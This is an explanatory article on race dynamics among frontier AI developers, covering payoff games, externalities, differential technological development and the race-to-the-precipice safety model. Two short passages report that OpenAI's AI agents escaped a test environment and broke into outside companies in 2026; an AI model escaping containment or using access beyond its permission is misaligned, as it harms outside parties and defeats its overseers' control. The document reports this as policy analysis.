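# Race pressures among developers of transformative AI

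## What a technology race is and why the order of arrival matters

A technology race is a competition to develop something new in which the first to succeed gets the largest reward. The term now often describes the contest to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The competitors are frontier developers, which are companies and state projects whose AI is at or near the most capable level yet reached. Race pressure is each developer's incentive to go faster or take less care because a rival may succeed first.

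Suppose two developers are racing to build transformative AI. Each can either take care, which means testing its system thoroughly and holding it back while doubts remain, or hurry. Both would prefer that both take care. But a developer that takes care while its rival hurries will probably lose the race, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

### Two developers, two choices

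*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), represents this fear with a table of payoffs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as people at all kinds of cognitive work.) The first number in each cell is what developer A gets, and the second is what developer B gets. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
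|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by taking care and 2 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same goes for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both hurry and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both took care.

The bottom-right cell is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. If one developer switched to taking care, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The top-left cell is better for both developers but is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by no longer taking care.

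If hurrying were more dangerous, a developer that hurried alone might get 2 instead of 4, and two that both hurried might get 1 each instead of 2.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by taking care if its rival takes care, but still does best by hurrying if its rival hurries. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both take care and one where both hurry. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each would hunt the stag if he were sure the other would too.

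Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is worth 3*p* to A, and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should take care if *p* is above one half. In the first table, no value of *p* is high enough to make taking care the better choice. The difference matters in practice because reassurance can solve a stag hunt but cannot by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma.

People who write about AI often conflate the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. Strictly, a company that would slow down given that assurance is in a stag hunt.

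*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first. The first gets a payoff *A* and the second a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country or both lowers each country's payoff by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, but loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game of the stag-hunt kind if *c*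 is larger.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if *c* is 1, but if *c* is 3, each would hold back if it trusted the other to hold back too.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result for the starker choice of whether to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and everyone gets 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the harm of losing control of the AI, and *q* is the probability of losing control. This is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). So if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times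 as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

The ratio is the weak point. As a reader replied under the essay, a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from dying of old age may value winning about as much as they fear disaster, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. In both models, the two sides act on what they believe about the danger, whether or not they are right. Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If instead one side thinks *c* is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the cautious side faces a rival that will hurry regardless.

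Rivals in a race may also sabotage each other as well as hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperation yields the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### A danger that others share

In the RAND example with *c* at 1, a country that accelerates takes 2 in expected prize from its rival and adds 1 in risk for each of them, while the total prize stays the same. The accelerating country gains 1 overall and its rival loses 3, but the accelerating country considers only its own gains and losses when it decides.

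Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision a negative externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, illustrate the idea in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Failed brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car, and safety regulation and the courts make carmakers answerable to both. Askell and colleagues expected those checks to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and because a large enough accident would do more harm than any company or insurer could pay for. Since a company can lose at most everything it owns, it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

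This also helps explain why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation and liability limit how careless they can be. Askell and colleagues want something similar for AI, where companies could keep competing on products and research while each kept to an agreed minimum of care.

As they acknowledge, their argument holds only if being first brings an advantage. Companies that arrive second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. In many markets, arriving second has been the better position, which weakens the case for hurrying there.

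### Who is competing, and for what

In the United States, Martin counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top companies, and Meta competes with them. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years.

Governments act as sponsors of AI companies. They fund or steer a technology, and so influence which version of it gets built. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. A year earlier, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Relations between governments and companies are not always friendly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next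 Generation of AI* cites press reports from June 2026 that Anthropic engineers were inside the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. It also reports that the Commerce Department ordered the company that month to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The United States and China may be only partly in the same race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that Beijing is more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building the most advanced model.

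Customers are the most ordinary prize. A company that wins them early can make it hard for them to leave, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Companies compete for investment in the same way, on a larger scale. When Martin wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI shares fell that week, after the heads of several leading companies had called for a slower pace, so a company that slows down for safety can expect its investors to react.

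States also want military strength and influence over technical standards. Some people in business and government expect far more from arriving first. They think AGI could give its owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. Their doubt matters a good deal because the size of the prize is one of the two factors that determine which of the games above applies.

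### Stopping, slowing and putting things in order

One kind of restraint that recurs in the debate is a pause, a temporary stop to making AI more capable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The term spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement whose signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (*Fortune*, 2026). The signatories want the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI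 employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Whether to use those tools is a separate decision, so the statement asks for less than some headlines suggested. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry, since people who believe that somebody will eventually build the technology see an indefinite pause as impractical but a slight slowdown as achievable.

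A sequencing agreement makes one technology or safeguard a condition for building another. A letter of September 2026 published by the New York State Assembly (2026) proposes something close to one. The frontier companies would negotiate a joint framework that third parties could verify, and would work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. This differs from a delay to a fixed date, which can arrive before the safeguard exists. The nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed such a delay in July, and wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

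### What waiting costs

The order in which technologies arrive matters because some technologies protect against others. A reliable method of controlling superintelligence, for example, is most useful if it exists before superintelligence does. But the helpful technology may not come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the example of nuclear fusion, which was used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but has yet to be used in a power station.

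Delaying a dangerous technology carries risks too. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, as the chance of an asteroid strike grows with every year that nobody can deflect one. Step risk comes from making a particular transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Delay can lower that step risk, but state risks accumulate in the meantime, and a controllable superintelligence might end many of them.

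McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final), and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add roughly 0.0001 percentage points a year. Counting only natural hazards, a ten-year delay would be much safer, because it lowers the risk from superintelligence to 40 percent and adds only 0.001 points of natural risk. Man-made dangers such as nuclear war are much larger than natural ones, and if together they exceeded one point a year, building superintelligence sooner would be safer. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the one-point figure for safety research, which McAleese calls very uncertain.

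The answer also changes with what counts as a loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the lives of people now alive, most of whom will die of disease or old age if medicine does not change. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching at once lengthens the average remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. That threshold assumes the only alternative is never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, waiting is often better, though usually for a few years at most. Someone who cares chiefly about humanity's long future would accept far longer delays, even if they agreed with all of Bostrom's arithmetic.

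Both calculations are based on a single decision-maker who is free to choose the date, but rival developers don't have that freedom. A developer that waits lowers the step risk for everyone, but only that developer loses its place in the race. This is the same externality as before, spread over time.

### Why a small lead seems valuable

Giving up a place in the race matters more if it is hard to win back, and many people think it might be, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. This is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that this could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The report added, as the Miami Herald noted, that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable. By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Writing code is only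 part of research, though, and critics doubted the warning, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Self-improvement can turn a fixed lead in time into a growing lead in capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose two developers are three months apart and each doubles its research ability every twelve months. The leader stays a quarter of a doubling ahead, or about 19 percent. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. After twelve months, the leader has completed one doubling and the follower none. A little over eleven months later, the leader is still three months ahead but has completed five doublings to the follower's two, which makes the leader eight times as capable.

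In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the political conclusion that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage and disputes it. Nobody knows whether progress would work this way. Real research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time, and any of these could stop the doublings from speeding up. Askell and colleagues considered a race with a definite finish line speculative, and thought AI development might instead be a race without end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Such a race would still reward speed, especially between close rivals, but a developer that fell behind one year could hope to catch up the next.

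Developers act on what they expect, so believing in a finish line can do harm even if none exists. Game-theory models cannot settle whether competition actually makes developers less careful, or whether any developer or sponsor can choose the order in which technologies arrive. They also cannot settle whether rivals that would all prefer a slower pace can agree on one when each has reason to suspect that the others will cheat.

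## Theory: can anyone choose which technology comes first?

Bostrom doubts that anyone can permanently prevent a profitable technology, but he thinks people can influence which technologies come before it. He first argued this in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* and returned to it in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### If everything arrives anyway

Bostrom began his 2002 argument by claiming that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little cheating does only a little damage. But if the ban is on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild and eat the biosphere, a single breach could wipe out life on Earth.

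Bostrom later generalised the point into the technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*. According to the conjecture, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This covers capabilities such as flight, but not every particular flying machine. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so most of them will never exist. The conjecture also doesn't specify when people will obtain each capability. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with an airscrew a few centuries before anyone built a helicopter.

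The order in which technologies arrive is still open because their dates aren't fixed. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they discovered vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, and the world would still have gained both ships and vaccines.

Bostrom calls acting on this possibility differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons. Research that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral by this standard.

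He may have given up on bans too soon. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares a leaky ban to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. The comparison works especially well when the aim is to change which technology comes first, because the ban then only has to hold until the protective technology is ready. Sandberg reviewed bans on products from margarine to blinding lasers and found none that held completely. They worked better where the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one body made and enforced the decision. Frontier AI meets the first condition, since its data centres are hard to hide, but falls far short of the second because so many people want it.

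### Superintelligence before or after other dangers

Bostrom's main example in 2002 was advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought both nanotechnology and superintelligence could destroy humanity. He concluded that superintelligence should come first, because it could help design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

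To illustrate the argument, suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 80 percent, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology.

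That comparison assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If it arrived some years after nanotechnology, safety researchers would have those extra years to work. It would then be better for nanotechnology to come first if the delay cut superintelligence's risk from 20 percent to below about 11 percent.

The example also assumes that a superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers, which Nielsen thinks is far from obvious. If it doubled the risk from nanotechnology to 20 percent instead of removing it, the chance of survival with superintelligence first would fall to 64 percent, the worst result so far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists new weapons, including some that could undermine nuclear deterrence, among the dangers of advanced AI. Sandberg notes that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet they invent things they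 cannot handle well.

Preferring superintelligence first is different from wanting it soon. In 2002 Bostrom wanted both. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, by 2014 he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. Someone who wants superintelligence to come late, but still before nanotechnology, should try to slow nanotechnology down and has no reason to hurry AI.

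### Copying a brain first

Bostrom allowed one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it as software, a process called whole brain emulation or uploading. If emulation is a safer route to superintelligence than AI built from scratch, early nanotechnology might be worth its dangers.

Grace's summary gives three reasons to hope that emulation comes first. People already have a lot of experience of how human minds behave. An emulation would inherit human values, which nobody knows how to write into a program. The change might also be slower, because emulations would at first be faster and more numerous people rather than a new kind of mind.

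Each of these reasons has a weakness. Experience with ordinary people is a poor guide to how a modified emulation would behave. A copy good enough to do a job might not be good enough to preserve the original person's values, and people's values are often not very nice anyway. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described an upload that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else, then prevents anyone else from uploading. A slower change would leave more time to respond, but would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge together, which Bostrom thought was bad.

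Emulation might also only postpone AI. If emulations then built it, humanity would face a second dangerous transition. That one should be easier, since emulated researchers would think quickly and be closer in ability to the AI they had to control. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to work without much interference.

The most serious objection is technology coupling, in which work on one technology tends to bring about another. Scientists learning to copy a whole brain might first learn enough to borrow some of its methods and could then build neuromorphic AI, which works partly like a brain but is not a copy of any person's brain. Such an AI would not necessarily have human values, and its builders might not fully understand the mechanisms they had borrowed.

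Suppose a sponsor is deciding whether to fund emulation, and AI built from scratch will come first if the sponsor does nothing. The risks in this table are invented.

| What comes first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | 30% |
| Emulation, then AI | 5% for emulation and 15% for the AI that follows, about 19% in all |
| Neuromorphic AI | 50% |

If funding emulation reliably produced emulation, it would cut the risk from 30 percent to 19 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the research leads to neuromorphic AI first, the overall risk is about 25 percent, so funding emulation is still worthwhile. If that chance is 60 percent, the overall risk is about 38 percent, and the sponsor would do better to do nothing. Funding emulation stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first exceeds about 35 percent.

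If the second transition is more dangerous, a much lower probability of neuromorphic AI is enough to make funding emulation a mistake. If AI built after emulation carried a 25 percent risk instead of 15 percent, that probability would be 6 percent. In both versions, the sponsor is right that emulation is safer than AI built from scratch, but funding it can still increase the danger.

Bostrom reached no firm verdict on whether to promote brain emulation. In Grace's summary, the case for promoting it is stronger for people who doubt that humans can solve the AI control problem, and who worry less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition. The case is also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because promoting emulation could then change which comes first. Since then, AI has advanced much further than emulation, and nobody has emulated a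 human brain.

### How competition settles the order

No sponsor weighed those risks before AI pulled ahead. Developers in a market work on whatever pays best at the time, and their separate choices determine the order in which technologies arrive.

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how adopters' choices can lead everyone to a worse technology. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and some prefer one technology while others prefer its rival. If by chance many early adopters prefer the same technology, it improves so much that even people who would have preferred the other one choose it. After that the rival never catches up, even if it would have been better in the long run.

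An invented example shows the same effect without chance. Path A is worth 10 to the first developer who takes it, and its value rises by 1 each time a developer takes it. Path B starts at 6 and rises by 3 each time. The first developer chooses A. The second can get 11 from A or 6 from B, so it also chooses A, and so does every developer after it. But if the first three developers had taken B, the fourth would get 15 from B, which is more than the 13 it would get from A if the first three had taken A.

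Suppose B is also the safer path. A sponsor could pay the first developer 4 and the second 1 to choose B, a total of 5, and the third would then choose it without being paid. If the sponsor waits until ten developers have taken A, A is worth 20, and the sponsor has to pay the next five developers 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2, a total of 40, before B can compete.

Acting early takes few resources, but people then know least about which path is safer. Sandberg connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. The people affected by a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

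Sponsors usually have their own reasons for subsidizing a technology. In 1986 the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied sponsors who own a technology and can therefore profit from its later success. Such a sponsor can sell below cost at first to attract users, then recover its losses once the technology is established. If only one of two technologies has a sponsor, it may win even if it is worse, because nobody will take early losses to promote the other. If both have sponsors, the technology that will be better later has the advantage. Its owner expects larger profits, so it can afford a bigger subsidy now and drive out a rival that cannot match it.

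A sponsor can sometimes choose which technology comes first. For example, the US Navy's early choice of reactor for its submarines influenced the design of most civilian nuclear power stations. But a sponsor will choose the safer technology only if it profits from safety or cares about safety for other reasons.

Markets do sometimes reward safety. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He thinks markets are much worse at encouraging safety when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, as it is with climate change.

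Even then, determined funders can change what is profitable. Sandberg describes how persistent investment in solar power paid off long after it began. Early funders paid for expensive electricity, but their spending helped make later panels cheap. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth.

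### A version for governments

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set out a policy version of Bostrom's idea for governments and other funders in *Differential technology development*, using low-emission energy as the model. Their online summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts technologies by how they affect one another's risks and divides the risk-reducing ones into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The examples here come from Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper.

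| Category | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Making dangerous viruses more transmissible |
| Risk-reducing: safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Risk-reducing: defensive | Leaves the dangerous technology as it is but reduces the risk from it | Vaccines against a whole class of viruses |
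| Risk-reducing: substitute | Brings similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

A government using this scheme would delay or stop some technologies that increase risk and fund ones that reduce it. It would only have to find pairs of technologies in which one reduces the risk from the other, so it could do this without accepting the completion conjecture or thinking about human extinction.

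Choosing which technology comes first also requires predicting what a technology will do and being able to change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and describe their approach as one way to generate policy options, to be used alongside broader governance. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, keeps that conclusion.

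Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are developing replacements that it could not break. They know what the danger is, they can work on the defence before such a computer exists, and their work does not bring quantum computers any closer. In AI, work on defences is seldom so separate from work that advances the dangerous technology.

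### When safety research also speeds up AI

Research that makes AI safer often also makes it more useful. Nielsen, like many others, thinks some work on alignment, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend, has probably brought superintelligence closer. AI companies often say they need to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this, but thinks building such systems also spreads powerful AI to people who will not align it.

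Other protective technologies are just as hard to classify. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought a country with a shield would be more willing to strike first. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, gives the example of flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbouring land.

One reply is that research can be worth funding even if it advances both sides, as long as it advances the protective side more. Suppose a safeguard is ten years away and the danger it protects against is eight. If a project brings the safeguard forward by four years and the danger by one, the safeguard will arrive first, in six years rather than the danger's seven. But a project that brings the safeguard forward by one year and the danger by two increases the danger's lead from two years to three. The researchers may honestly call both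 projects safety work.

Those numbers are hard to estimate. Sandberg thinks it is easiest when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. AI is extremely general-purpose, so by that reasoning its effects would be among the hardest to estimate. A developer that hopes to sell a technology is also a poor judge of its effects. Nielsen wants people from different backgrounds to assess each line of work independently and to repeat the assessment regularly.

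### When nobody can predict the order

In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg suggests that if Cold War military censors could miss the work's military value, anyone else has little hope of recognizing such value in advance.

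In 2002 Bostrom himself counted superintelligence as a technology worth promoting because it would reduce other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether such judgements just reflect what people worry about at the time.

AI could also make predictions about other fields wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects it to speed up computer science and computational biology more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If so, someone might be able to design a dangerous virus on a computer years before a drug against it completed trials. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards they need, though it also suggests AI could help forecast dangerous capabilities.

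Sandberg answers that some predictions are much easier than others. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can watch what the early versions do.

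Uncertainty about a technology can be a reason to wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a decision-maker who learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because it cannot be undone, so holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later. However, waiting also delays benefits that people want soon.

As an invented example, suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Building it now is worth 2 on average. Waiting a year reduces any value by a tenth. If the year reveals whether the technology is safe, the decision-maker can choose not to build it if it is dangerous, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. If the year reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 1.8, and building now is slightly better.

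So the case for waiting depends on what people would learn in the meantime, and sometimes they learn more by going ahead. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies.

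### When a rival takes the path instead

A developer that avoids a dangerous path may just leave it to someone else. The completion conjecture can also encourage racing. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (quoted in Wen 2024, *Differential technology development*) that it matters who develops a technology as well as when. A developer that considers itself careful may conclude that it should develop the technology before a careless rival does. Most developers consider themselves careful, so most can reach that conclusion.

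Well-meaning developers can also make mistakes, and a single mistake may be enough for a dangerous technology to be built. Sandberg discusses this as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the technology is safe to build. The chance that at least one builds it is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with twenty.

The same arithmetic favours protective technologies, because one willing funder is enough. If five funders each have an even chance of seeing the value of a safeguard, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one pays for it. A sponsor acting alone can therefore usually do more by speeding up protection than by refusing to build something dangerous. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a broader philosophy centred on this preference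 for protective technology.

But rivals respond to defences too. *Doubting deterrence by denial* recounts that when the United States and the Soviet Union developed missile defences, each responded to the other's with decoys and multiple-warhead missiles. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that peace comes more from statecraft than from inventions, although it considers some defensive work promising, especially in biotechnology.

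Refusing to build a dangerous technology can still delay its arrival. If the leading developer is six months ahead and stops working on it, the technology may arrive up to six months later. That delay could be very valuable if a safeguard is nearly finished, but it makes little difference if the safeguard is ten years away.

A sponsor that controls something every rival needs can impose a longer delay. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks it might take a rival well over a decade to match those machines. But restricting chips slows everything that depends on them, including safety research, so it works better for delaying AI as a whole than for choosing which part comes first.

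## Theory: models in which each developer chooses its level of care once

Developers can choose how carefully to build their own technology even if they cannot choose which technology comes first. The payoff tables above gave them only two choices, taking care or hurrying, and treated them as equals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety and lets some teams be better at building AI than others. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models build on it.

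### The race to the precipice

Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because the losers never run an AI.

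Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 means that the runner-up can draw level by taking 0.2 less care than the leader. The lead does not represent a length of time.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds the rival's success. A team with enmity 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity can be high even without dislike if coming second is worth very little, as in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

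### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d* and chooses safety *s*. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. So *d*/*e* is the most safety the leader can afford before the runner-up gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win. It has no reason to take less care than this limit allows, because it would win anyway and would only make a disaster more likely.

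With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead gives a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

In the model, the teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice they might reach the same equilibrium through small cuts. Take the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose both teams start at full safety. The leader would win, which is worth 0.5 to the runner-up. By cutting its safety to just under 0.8, the runner-up can win instead and get almost 0.8. The leader then cuts just enough to get back in front, and they keep cutting in turn until the leader is at 0.4 and the runner-up at 0.2. The runner-up stops there because overtaking would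 get it no more than 0.2, and it already gets that much, half of 0.4, by letting the leader win.

The leader still wins, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the runner-up's from 0.5 to 0.2. Both would gain from an agreement to stay at full safety. At enmity 1, only the leader would gain, since the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success however safe the leader is.

### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

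Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with a private case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information case, in which no team knows even its own. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and a disaster is less likely in all three cases.

When none of the *n* teams has any information, each has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes its own AI slightly more dangerous, which matters only in the 1/*n* of cases where it wins. The gain and loss balance when safety is μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, safety is 1.

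In the private case, a team with capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
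| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

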